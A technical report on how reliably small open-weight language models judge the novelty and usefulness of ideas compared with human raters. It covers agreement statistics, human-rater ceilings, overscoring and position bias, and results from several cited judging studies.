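# How reliable are small open language models as judges of novelty and usefulness, compared with human raters?

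## What is being judged, and how agreement is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare texts, such as news summaries, chatbot answers or research proposals, in place of a human rater. When the texts are ideas, researchers usually want scores for novelty, meaning how new or unusual an idea is relative to a stated comparison set, and for usefulness, meaning how well the idea would serve its purpose. Human raters are slow and expensive, and having three people rate each of a thousand ideas takes three thousand judgements per quality. Many researchers now use a model instead, often a small one that runs on their own computer. Whether the model can replace human raters depends on how closely its scores follow theirs, and the measured agreement can change greatly with the choice of statistic.

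Few studies have compared small models with human raters on both novelty and usefulness. Much of the evidence comes from larger or closed models, or concerns other qualities such as the coherence of a summary, so it may not apply to small models judging novelty and usefulness.

### How an LLM judge produces a score

The researcher writes a prompt that contains the task, the text to score and usually a rubric (written instructions that define the quality being judged and often describe what each score means). The prompt ends with a request for a number, say from 1 to 5. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software picks the most probable token, and repeated runs mostly give the same score.

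A score can also be calculated without having the model pick a single rating. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had Qwen2.5 models rate news summaries and took the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. A model that puts half its probability on 3 and half on 4 then gives a score of 3.5. Anyone who runs a model locally has these probabilities, but a company that sells access to a model over the internet may not release them.

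In pointwise judging, the model scores one item at a time. In pairwise judging, it sees two items and chooses the better one, which ranks the items but doesn't score them.

In this report, a small open model is an instruction-tuned, open-weight model with at most about 14 billion parameters. After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests paired with suitable responses, so it answers "rate this idea from 1 to 5" with a rating. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers set by training, so that others can download and run it. The developer may still keep the training data secret. "Small" has no fixed boundary, but about 14 billion parameters is a workable upper limit because, at two bytes per parameter, a model that size takes 28 gigabytes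 of memory, close to the most that a single high-end consumer graphics card can hold.

Researchers most often give cost as their reason for choosing a small open judge, but the saving depends on how they run it. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, cost $0.20 per million input tokens, compared with $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-4o-mini, which is closed, and GPT-oss 120B, which is open but much larger, both cost $0.15. A researcher who pays for hosted access therefore saves nothing by choosing a small open model over these two. A group can save money by running a small model on hardware it already owns.

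The other reasons are stronger. A local judge keeps the texts on the researcher's machine, which matters for unpublished research ideas and for the answers of study participants who never agreed to have them sent to a company. Downloaded weights also stay the same, whereas a company can update or withdraw a hosted model halfway through a study or before anyone tries to repeat it.

### Novelty, usefulness and the people who rate them

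Psychologists commonly define creativity as a combination of novelty and usefulness. *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* describes creative work as both original and adapted to the constraints of its task or domain. A plan can be novel but unworkable, or sensible but already familiar to everyone. Studies often refer to novelty as originality, and to usefulness as utility, value or effectiveness. The terms for usefulness are not always interchangeable, since a device can work exactly as intended and still be of no value to anyone.

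Novelty also depends on what an idea is compared with. An idea can be new to the person who had it, rare among the answers in one sample, or absent from the published literature. If the prompt is only "How novel is this?", a human rater and a model may compare the idea with different things.

Some evidence suggests that asking for a single "creativity" score leads a model to give novelty more weight than usefulness. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate the importance of 26 standards that people use to judge creative ideas, on a scale from 1 to 7. The novelty standards averaged 6.07 and the usefulness standards 4.13. Feasibility got 3.35, below the midpoint. None of the six was a small open model, and Lyu and colleagues point out that the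 standards a model rates as important may not be the ones that drive its scores. Still, these results are a good reason to ask about novelty and usefulness separately.

The most familiar test for short ideas is the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a brick. In *Puffed Up Creativity?*, a study of narcissism and creativity, raters counted building a wall as a usual use and keeping fit with the brick as an unusual one. Other studies grade each answer. In *Controlling stimulus ambiguity reduces spurious creative ideation variance*, four raters used a five-point scale from 0 for a common use to 4 for a highly original and rare one, and the researchers excluded any use that was impossible in principle. Usefulness matters to such a score only in that impossible uses are excluded. Agreement with people on this task therefore shows that a judge can follow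 human ratings of novelty, but reveals very little about how well it judges usefulness.

The grading procedure in that study is the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Trained or knowledgeable people rate each product, and the researcher averages their scores. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* sets out Amabile's rules. Judges should have experience in the domain, work separately, see the products in random order, and rate them against each other rather than against a fixed standard. Because no instrument measures creativity, the technique relies on agreement between judges. If informed people who have not conferred give similar scores, the average probably reflects something in the products. Lyu and colleagues followed this procedure, having three trained evaluators rate 1,103 ideas about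 workplace problems and water conservation on a seven-point scale.

The rule that raters work apart matters because seeing each other's scores can raise their agreement. For SummEval, a widely used collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, three experts scored every summary twice, and in the second round they could see their colleagues' first-round scores. Narayanan notes that their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of that gain may come from correcting careless errors, but some surely comes from the experts moving towards each other's scores.

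An LLM judge that scores pointwise, seeing only one idea at a time, breaks a different rule, that ideas should be rated against each other. Lyu and colleagues avoided this by showing each model the ideas in batches of 25, reshuffling the batches five times and averaging each idea's five scores. A small judge could work the same way, though a small model may have more trouble with such long prompts.

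### Statistics that compare two sets of scores

Suppose that $h_i$ is the average human score for idea $i$, $j_i$ is the judge's score for the same idea, and there are $n$ ideas. The most common statistic is the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(j_i - \bar{j})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2 \, \sum_i (j_i - \bar{j})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation equals 1 when the judge's scores, plotted against the human scores, lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they lie on a falling line. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs of ideas that the judge and the humans put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. A common version, tau-b, adjusts the divisor for ties.

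None of these changes if the judge adds two points to every score. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, puts it, two raters can correlate perfectly and still be systematically offset. To catch an offset one has to compare the numbers themselves. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between judge and humans, and signed bias is the average gap with its sign left on:

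$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |j_i - h_i| \qquad\qquad \text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (j_i - h_i)$$

A positive bias means the judge scores ideas higher than the humans do, on average. Bias and MAE are both necessary because a judge that scores half the ideas two points too high and the rest two points too low has a bias of zero but an MAE of 2.

Cohen's kappa is for categories, such as "first answer better" and "second answer better". It compares the observed share of matching verdicts, $p_o$, with the share $p_e$ that would match by chance given how often each rater uses each category:

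$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Correcting for chance can make a large difference. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences, Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B matched the experts on 81% of pairs but had a kappa of only 0.41. Chance probably explains only part of that gap, since 81% agreement gives a kappa of 0.62 when the two verdicts are used equally often. The 81% excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, which presumably account for much of the remaining gap. For ordered scores, a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

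Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$. Here $D_o$ measures how much the raters actually disagree, and $D_e$ measures how much they would disagree by chance. It works with any number of raters, even when some scores are missing. It also works for categories, ranks or numbers, once the researcher has chosen how to measure the distance between two ratings.

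That leaves the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which many studies of numerical ratings prefer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use it to test whether agreement changes with the score range, precisely because Pearson's $r$ would miss a shift in level. Lay the scores out in a table with $n$ rows for the ideas and $k$ columns for the raters. An analysis of variance splits the variation in the table into a mean square for differences between ideas ($MS_I$), one for differences between the raters' average levels ($MS_R$), and one for whatever is left over ($MS_E$). These give an estimate of how much variance comes from the ideas, from the raters' levels and from the remainder:

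$$V_{\text{ideas}} = \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{k} \qquad V_{\text{raters}} = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{n} \qquad V_{\text{rest}} = MS_E$$

The coefficient is the ideas' share of the total:

$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{V_{\text{ideas}}}{V_{\text{ideas}} + V_{\text{raters}} + V_{\text{rest}}}$$

The A stands for absolute agreement and the 1 for a single rater. When a judge is compared with the human average, $k$ is 2. Other versions have similar names, including a consistency version that ignores differences between the raters' average scores. A reader therefore cannot tell from "ICC = 0.80" alone whether the judge's scores matched the human scores or only followed the same pattern.

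### A judge that ranks well and scores badly

Take five ideas with average human novelty scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge that is generous and sparing with its range:

| Idea | Human mean | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The differences add up to 7, so the MAE is 7/5 = 1.4. No difference is negative, so the bias is 1.4 as well. For the ICC, the mean squares come to 2.15 for ideas, 4.90 for raters and 0.65 for the remainder. The variances are then (2.15 − 0.65)/2 = 0.75 for ideas, (4.90 − 0.65)/5 = 0.85 for raters and 0.65 for the rest, and

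$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.85 + 0.65} = \frac{0.75}{2.25} = 0.33$$

The other statistics follow from the same ten numbers:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson $r$ | 0.87 |
| Spearman | 0.87 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.77 |
| ICC(A,1) | 0.33 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distance) | 0.16 |
| Cohen's kappa (exact matches) | 0.00 |

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) labels a Pearson correlation of 0.80 or more between an LLM judge and human raters "very strong". A judge can reach that level and still do no better than chance by Cohen's kappa. This happens if, for example, it matches the exact human score one time in five, and chance alone would produce that many matches given how often the judge and the humans use each score.

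The right number depends on how the judge will be used. A researcher who wants the best two ideas out of five can rely on this judge, since D and E get its top scores. But a researcher who keeps every idea that scores 4 or more will keep all five, while the human raters would have kept two. The judge's scores also don't show whether C is better than A.

The judge's scores are too high on average, and their spread is too narrow. Subtracting 1.4 from every score corrects the average but lowers the MAE only to 0.88, because the judge still gives five different ideas just two distinct values. The consistency version of the ICC, which ignores differences in level, is 0.54. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend comparing the consistency and absolute-agreement versions, because a clearly higher consistency figure indicates systematic bias in the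 scores.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) found this pattern in real judges. It compared 33 judge set-ups with workers who rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant acceptable without edits. The set-ups used models from six families, most of them large, though one was the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The ratings measured acceptability at work, which is related to usefulness but not the same. When a worker preferred one answer to another, 25 of the 33 set-ups put the pair in the worker's order at least 60% of the time, counting a tie as half, which is modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. But the workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

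Most of these judges were too harsh, with a median bias of −1.18 points, so researchers cannot assume that an LLM judge will be too generous. Even a small bias can change many decisions. GPT-OSS-120B had a bias of only +0.12 points but still accepted about 78% of the answers, because many of its scores were close to the cut-off and a small shift moved them past it. Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly the same score to everything and ranked one answer above the other in only 5.1% of the pairs. It was right on 63% of those pairs, but that figure is misleading unless it is reported with the share of pairs it covers.

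### The human ceiling

Human ratings are noisy too. In Lyu and Thompson's data, only one worker rated each answer, and another worker might well have given a different score. This noise lowers correlations even when the judge is faultless. The human ceiling is the highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach, given how much the human raters disagree with each other.

To compute it one starts from reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the ideas rather than from the raters. The reliability of a single rater, $R_1$, is also the correlation to expect between two single raters. Averaging over $n$ raters cancels some of the noise, and the Spearman–Brown formula says how much:

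$$R_n = \frac{n R_1}{1 + (n-1) R_1}$$

If one rater's reliability is 0.30, the mean of three has a reliability of (3 × 0.30)/(1 + 2 × 0.30) = 0.90/1.60 = 0.56. A perfect judge, one whose scores equal the true values, has an expected correlation with that mean of √0.56 = 0.75, which is the ceiling for any judge. The formula takes the square root because only the raters' mean contains noise. With ten raters instead of three, the ceiling rises to 0.90. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of ratings of word meaning, uses this formula and checks it by splitting eight raters into two halves and correlating the halves. The two methods gave ceilings within 0.005 of each other.

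A judge that correlates at 0.50 with three such raters has therefore reached two thirds of the highest correlation possible, so it would be wrong to call it half as good as a person. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, one trained evaluator's creativity ratings had a reliability of 0.45 and the mean of three had 0.71, which puts the ceiling at 0.84. The average rating of the six models correlated at 0.50 with the human mean, or about 0.59 after dividing by the ceiling, so noise in the human ratings doesn't explain most of the gap between the models and the human panel. In the study of stimulus ambiguity, the mean of four people's Alternative Uses ratings had a reliability of 0.93 and a ceiling of about 0.96, so noise in those ratings would have almost no effect on a judge's correlation with them.

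Studies often conflate the ceiling for an ideal judge with the level of a typical human rater. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both the ceiling, described above, and the correlation between one human rater and the mean of the rest. With a single-rater reliability of 0.30, one rater's scores correlate at only 0.37 with the mean of two others. A judge can comfortably exceed 0.37 and still be far below the ceiling of 0.75.

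Even this comparison can mislead if the judge and the human rater are compared with averages of different numbers of people. A judge exactly as noisy as one human rater would correlate at 0.41 with the mean of three people, and would appear to beat the person who got 0.37 against the mean of two, only because one more rater was averaged. The same problem arises in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), where five large judges and three human raters scored answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On task quality, meaning whether an answer met checkable requirements, the judges correlated at 0.52 with the mean of all three humans, which makes them seem better than the humans, who correlated at 0.47 with each other. In a fair comparison, with one human at a time, the judges correlated at 0.42, slightly worse than the humans.

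The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If the raters have seen each other's scores, as in SummEval's second round, their errors are not independent, and the estimates of reliability and the ceiling are too high. The formula further assumes that the noise is equally large for every item, although people may agree about a dull idea and disagree about a strange one. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives an estimate of the ceiling that allows the noise to vary between items. Finally, the ceiling is an expected value, so a judge can exceed it by luck when there are only 30 or 40 ideas.

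The most serious limitation of a ceiling is that it measures only the noise within one panel of raters, not whether a different panel would have given different scores. SummEval has ratings of the same 1,600 summaries from the three experts and from five crowdworkers, on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Both panels appear reliable when considered separately. For coherence, Narayanan puts the reliability of the averages at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, with ceilings of 0.89 and 0.91. But the small judge Qwen2.5-7B had an average correlation across the four qualities of 0.48 with the experts and 0.05 with the crowdworkers.

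A single crowdworker's scores correlated at more than 0.6 with the mean of the other four, which suggests that the crowd was not simply careless. Yet the experts' average predicted the crowd's scores no better than a judge did, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. Narayanan could not establish the cause, and this is one dataset about summaries. There is no obvious reason to expect better agreement on novelty, since experts in a field and laypeople know different sets of existing ideas. A figure for agreement "with humans" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the raters were.

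### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a judge reliable may mean that it gives the same item the same rating each time, that it agrees with other judges, or that it agrees with human raters. They often cite evidence for one of these as support for another.

Self-consistency is how often a judge repeats its own score for the same item under the same prompt. Researchers run the judge several times, then either count exact repeats or treat the runs as separate raters and compute Krippendorff's alpha, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) does. Neither method needs human ratings. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges returned the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1, so a low temperature can be enough to make a judge look consistent.

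A judge can repeat its verdicts perfectly and still judge badly, for example by always preferring whichever answer comes first. In Norman and colleagues' tests on paired chatbot answers, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts from run to run (test–retest figure of at least 0.95) but had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. When pairs were shown in both orders, its choices split about 69 to 31 between first and second place, whereas an unbiased judge's would split close to 50 to 50. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar pattern in pointwise scoring, where two local judges of 7 and 8 billion parameters repeated their scores almost exactly but followed human quality ratings only weakly.

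Agreement between different models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were trained on much the same text in similar ways and can share a mistake. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the correlations among judges, among human raters, and between the two groups on the same items. For linguistic acceptability, whether an answer reads as natural language, the correlation was 0.36 among the five judges and also among the humans, but only 0.21 between judges and humans. The judges' shared standard therefore differed partly from the humans'. For task quality, which had checkable requirements, agreement between judges and humans was much closer to the level of agreement among humans, reaching 88% of it. Novelty and usefulness have no answer key, so the acceptability result is more likely to apply to them. None of the five judges was small, so extending these findings to small models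 is an inference.

Averaging a panel of model judges therefore cannot replace human ratings, because it removes the noise specific to each model but keeps the errors they share. More clearly worded rubrics do not necessarily help either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), they brought five judges' ratings closer to one another but not closer to human ratings.

Human agreement is how closely a judge's scores match those of human raters, as measured by a named statistic. It is the only one of these properties that bears directly on whether the judge can replace the raters. Self-consistency still matters because it limits how high that agreement can be. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.60 from run to run and the human mean has a reliability of 0.56, the highest correlation to expect between the judge's scores and the human mean is the square root of 0.60 × 0.56, or 0.58, even if both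 measure exactly the same quality apart from noise.

A judge can show low agreement with human raters because its scores are unstable, or because they are stable but follow a different standard. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) diagnoses these two problems separately. A researcher can distinguish them with fairly little computation by running the judge five or ten times at a temperature above 0 and averaging the scores. If agreement with people rises, noise was part of the problem. If it doesn't, more runs of the same judge will not help.

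## How small judges compare with people and with larger judges

Tiwari's study used the same texts to measure how consistent two small judges were with themselves and how closely they agreed with human raters, though both the texts and the human ratings are unusual.

### Repeating a score without matching people

Tiwari used an instruction-tuned version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to answer 100 questions three times each. The questions were split evenly among factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people rated every answer for overall quality from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B then rated the same 300 answers three times each, using a rubric that listed correctness, instruction following, completeness, clarity and any constraints on the writing. The rubric had no separate question about novelty or usefulness.

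| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with the human mean | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| 95% interval for that correlation | 0.145 to 0.405 | 0.178 to 0.491 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.258 | 0.303 |
| Mean absolute error (points out of 100) | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Bias (points out of 100) | +23.0 | +9.5 |

LLaMA-3-8B repeated itself more often than Qwen2.5-7B and was further from the human scores, by about nine points on average. The two correlations are too uncertain to show which model ranks answers better.

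Most of the error came from overscoring. The MAE adds overscoring to underscoring, while the bias subtracts underscoring from overscoring, so half their sum gives the overscoring. For LLaMA-3-8B that is (27.7 + 23.0)/2 = 25.4 points, or 92% of its error. For Qwen2.5-7B the share is 76%. Subtracting the average excess would leave the correlations unchanged, and averaging more runs would help little because the runs barely differ. When Tiwari controlled for answer length, the correlations became 0.265 and 0.364, so length doesn't explain the disagreement.

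Writing is the closest of the five categories to judging ideas, and its correlations with human ratings were only 0.156 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.132 for Qwen2.5-7B. Each category had only 60 answers, so a correlation below about 0.25 could easily be chance. There is therefore no good evidence that either judge's ratings of writing tracked people's ratings. Both judges did best on factual questions, at 0.592 and 0.678, where a judge with the right information can check the answer.

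One weakness of the study is that such a small GPT-2 model writes very poor answers, half of them no longer than 77 characters. If people scored most of these near zero, almost any error by a judge would be an overestimate, and the bias might be smaller on better texts.

The human raters also agreed with each other almost perfectly. The average correlation between two of the nine was 0.967, and no pair fell below 0.939. By comparison, a single trained evaluator in Lyu and colleagues' creativity study had a reliability of 0.45. The answers may have fallen into two obvious groups, a few right and most wrong. If so, the judges missed distinctions that nine people found easy, and the result is worse for them than it looks. Or the raters may have shared an answer key or another guide that pulled their scores together, though Tiwari reports that they worked independently. Tiwari doesn't say who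 the raters were, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. Either way, the human ceiling is 0.998, so noise in the human average cannot account for correlations around 0.3.

A judge can also be perfectly self-consistent by giving every text the same score, and some models do this. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 open models on counterspeech, meaning replies that argue against hateful posts. Five people with research backgrounds in the subject had scored 1,400 human-written replies. The models scored relevance, coherence and aggressiveness from 1 to 5, and "suitableness", meaning whether someone could post the reply without editing it, from 1 to 3. Each model used three prompts: a definition of the quality, the definition plus scored examples, and the definition plus a list of questions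 to consider.

That makes 12 combinations of prompt and quality per model. Llama 3.1 8B, Command R 7B, Mistral 22B and Command R+ 104B gave every reply a score of 1 in 47 of their 48 combinations. Identical scores cannot show which reply is better. Two of these models have far more than 14 billion parameters, so the failure is not limited to small judges. The set-up may have contributed, because Alali and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and allowed the models to output only a score. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, might have recovered some differences between the replies, because the probability of a 1 can vary even when 1 is always the most likely score. Researchers can detect this failure without human ratings by counting how often the judge gives each score.

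### How closely the better small judges follow experts

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges of SummEval's 1,600 news summaries. Each model scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table gives each model's agreement with the expert ratings, averaged over the four qualities. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily than the MAE does.

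| Judge | Parameters (billions) | Spearman correlation with experts | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1 | −0.01 | 1.69 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3 | 0.08 | 1.19 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 0.32 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 0.32 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 | 0.22 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 0.43 | 1.05 |
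| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 0.38 | 1.16 |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 3.8 | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 0.52 | 1.12 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14 | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 | 0.49 | 1.54 |

Phi-4 did best, at 0.52. On coherence alone it reached 0.62, roughly 70% of the 0.89 ceiling that Narayanan estimated for the same expert ratings. It scored 0.42 on fluency, which was also the weakest quality for most of the better judges. This agreement is useful for comparing large groups of summaries, where individual errors average out, but it is too weak to trust the score of any one summary.

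Often, one judge ranks the summaries better while another has the smaller typical error. Qwen2.5-3B ranked the summaries as well as Qwen2.5-7B did, but its typical error was almost two points on a five-point scale. LLaMA-3.1-8B had the smallest typical error of all 16 models but ranked the summaries worse than ten of them. If most human scores fall close together, a judge that gives every summary a score near them will have small errors even if it can't tell good summaries from bad ones.

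Two of these results resemble Tiwari's. Qwen2.5-7B had a Spearman correlation of 0.32 with the experts on summaries and 0.30 with the nine raters on GPT-2's answers. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA models, which were slightly different versions, had correlations of 0.29 and 0.26. The texts, raters and rubrics all differed, so the strange texts in Tiwari's study are probably not the only reason for its low correlations.

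Laddha and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.36 between Qwen2.5-7B and the SummEval experts, while Narayanan obtained an average correlation of 0.48 on the same summaries. Narayanan used probability-weighted scores, whereas Laddha and colleagues had the model write out a score, and the prompts also differed. Nobody has isolated the cause, but the gap of 0.12 is larger than the gain from replacing Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-14B, so the way a researcher extracts a score may matter as much as a threefold increase in model size.

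Small models look much better when there is a correct answer to check against. Laddha and colleagues also gave their judges two other models' solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning, along with the right answers, and asked whether each solution was correct. Phi-4 was right 89.6% of the time and Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, 88.2%. Their agreement with human ratings of summaries on SummEval differed much more, at 0.52 and 0.38. Across all 16 judges, accuracy at checking answers correlated at 0.84 with agreement with human ratings on SummEval. This accuracy can help rule out bad judges, but it is a poor guide to how closely a good one will agree with people when there is no answer key. The summary results are a better guide for novelty and usefulness, though applying them to those qualities is an inference.

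Agreement also depends on which quality the judge scores, even when the texts and raters stay the same. In the counterspeech study, using the prompt with only a definition, Qwen2.5-7B had a Spearman correlation with the experts of 0.38 on coherence, 0.12 on relevance and −0.04 on suitableness. Suitableness is the closest of the four qualities to usefulness, and the highest correlation on it among all 36 combinations of model and prompt was 0.053. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B had a correlation of −0.27, so it tended to rank replies in the opposite order to the experts.

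This result comes from one dataset that rates an unusual quality. The experts judged half of these human-written replies unsuitable, so they may have applied a standard that the short definition didn't convey. The result is still a reason for caution about usefulness ratings, because it shows that a model can agree moderately well with people on whether a text makes a coherent argument and still fail completely at judging whether anyone should use it.

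In the counterspeech study, Qwen2.5-7B matched the experts' ranking of replies on coherence better than it matched their actual scores, with a correlation of 0.38 but a weighted kappa of only 0.16. No model of any size had a weighted kappa above 0.19. About 95% of the replies had an expert coherence score of 1 or 2, which left little variation for a judge to track. Alali and colleagues treat the experts' scores as a fixed reference and don't estimate how closely another human rater could match them, so noise in those scores could explain part of the low agreement.

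### Position bias in very small models

Pairwise judging avoids the problem of overly generous judges, but a very small model may choose a text because of its position in the prompt. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare about 50,000 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Each model chose the better response overall in each pair, then judged which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy, novelty and originality. The models repeated every attribute comparison with the two responses in the opposite order.

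Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B picked whichever response came second about 80% of the time. The 0.8B model picked the same response in both orders in 17% of comparisons, and the 2B model in 11%. Picking at random, with an 80% chance of choosing the second response, would give the same response in both orders 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The models' rates are lower partly because they sometimes picked neither response, but rates below 32% suggest that position determined most of the answers. Cao and colleagues left both models out of their main analysis of agreement between judges.

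The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and keep only the consistent verdicts. With these two models, that would discard between five sixths and nine tenths of the data. The other 19 judges gave consistent answers in 27% to 64% of comparisons. These rates are low partly because two responses often don't differ on a given attribute.

Position bias weakens as models get larger, but it doesn't disappear at 4 billion parameters. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B still split its choices about 69 to 31 between the two positions. The two worst cases here come from one model family, so they don't establish a general size below which pairwise judging fails. They are still a reason to swap the order of some pairs before relying on the choices of a model with 2 billion parameters or fewer.

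Somewhat larger models that give every item the same score can still agree with experts more than chance would predict when they compare items in pairs. Command R 7B gave every counterspeech reply a 1 when it scored replies one at a time. When Alali and colleagues instead asked it which of two replies to the same post was more coherent, allowing ties, its agreement with the experts was weak but clearly above chance, with a kappa between 0.18 and 0.22 depending on the prompt.

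Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, agreed better with the experts on coherence when it scored replies separately. Its direct choices had a kappa of 0.19 with the plain prompt, but the kappa rose to 0.31 when Alali and colleagues used its separate scores to pick the better reply in each pair. The comparison may favour separate scores, because the experts' preferences were also derived from separate scores rather than direct comparisons. Neither method was reliably better across all the models, so a researcher with a few dozen human ratings could try both.

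### Is a larger judge closer to people?

Size matters a great deal among the smallest models. In the Qwen3 series, the correlation with SummEval's experts rises from 0.05 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.22 at 1.7 billion and 0.43 at 4 billion. Going from 4 to 14 billion adds only 0.06. With 1,600 summaries, the sampling error is at least 0.02, so that 0.06 gain is probably real, but the steps from 4 to 8 billion and from 8 to 14 billion could each be noise.

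Other model families level off at different sizes. Qwen2.5 does not improve between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but LLaMA 3 improves from 0.08 to 0.29 between 3 and 8 billion, and Phi-4 scores 0.14 higher than Phi-4-mini.

Cao and colleagues tested one model family, Qwen3.5, across a much wider range of sizes. The table shows how often each model chose the same response as the reference label on 11,765 pairs of responses, where guessing would match the label half the time. About two thirds of the labels record human preferences. The rest come from other AI models or from the benchmarks' own criteria, so the figures only partly measure agreement with people.

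| Qwen3.5 model | Total parameters (billions) | Parameters active per token (billions) | Match with reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 47.9% |
| 2B | 2 | 2 | 59.3% |
| 4B | 4 | 4 | 63.8% |
| 9B | 9 | 9 | 66.7% |
| 27B | 27 | 27 | 70.8% |
| 122B-A10B | 122 | 10 | 69.0% |
| 397B-A17B | 397 | 17 | 69.1% |

The table is poor evidence that a judge gains nothing beyond 27 billion parameters. Agreement drops slightly above 27 billion total parameters, but the two largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Agreement rises with active parameters, from 66.7% at 9 billion to 69.0% at 10 billion, 69.1% at 17 billion and 70.8% at 27 billion. Cao and colleagues also screened the pairs by whether Qwen3.5-27B's judgements stayed the same when the order changed, which may have inflated that model's agreement.

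The comparison among the 21 models is better evidence of how much accuracy a small judge loses. The most accurate was Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, at 72.7%. Qwen3.5-9B scored six points lower with about one three-hundredth of the parameters. Guessing would score 50%, and Qwen3.5-9B's improvement over that was roughly three quarters of Kimi-K3's.

Some of the remaining gap comes from how judges weigh the attributes they compare. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to each model's 87 attribute comparisons to predict the reference labels. With 256 labels from each dataset, Qwen3.5-9B reached 70.8%, the same as the unadjusted Qwen3.5-27B. The new weights also raised the larger model to 72.5%, so the gap shrank from 4.1 points to 1.7. The smaller model apparently detected many of the differences between responses but weighted them differently from the people or benchmarks behind the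 labels. However, the method takes 174 model calls to judge one pair.

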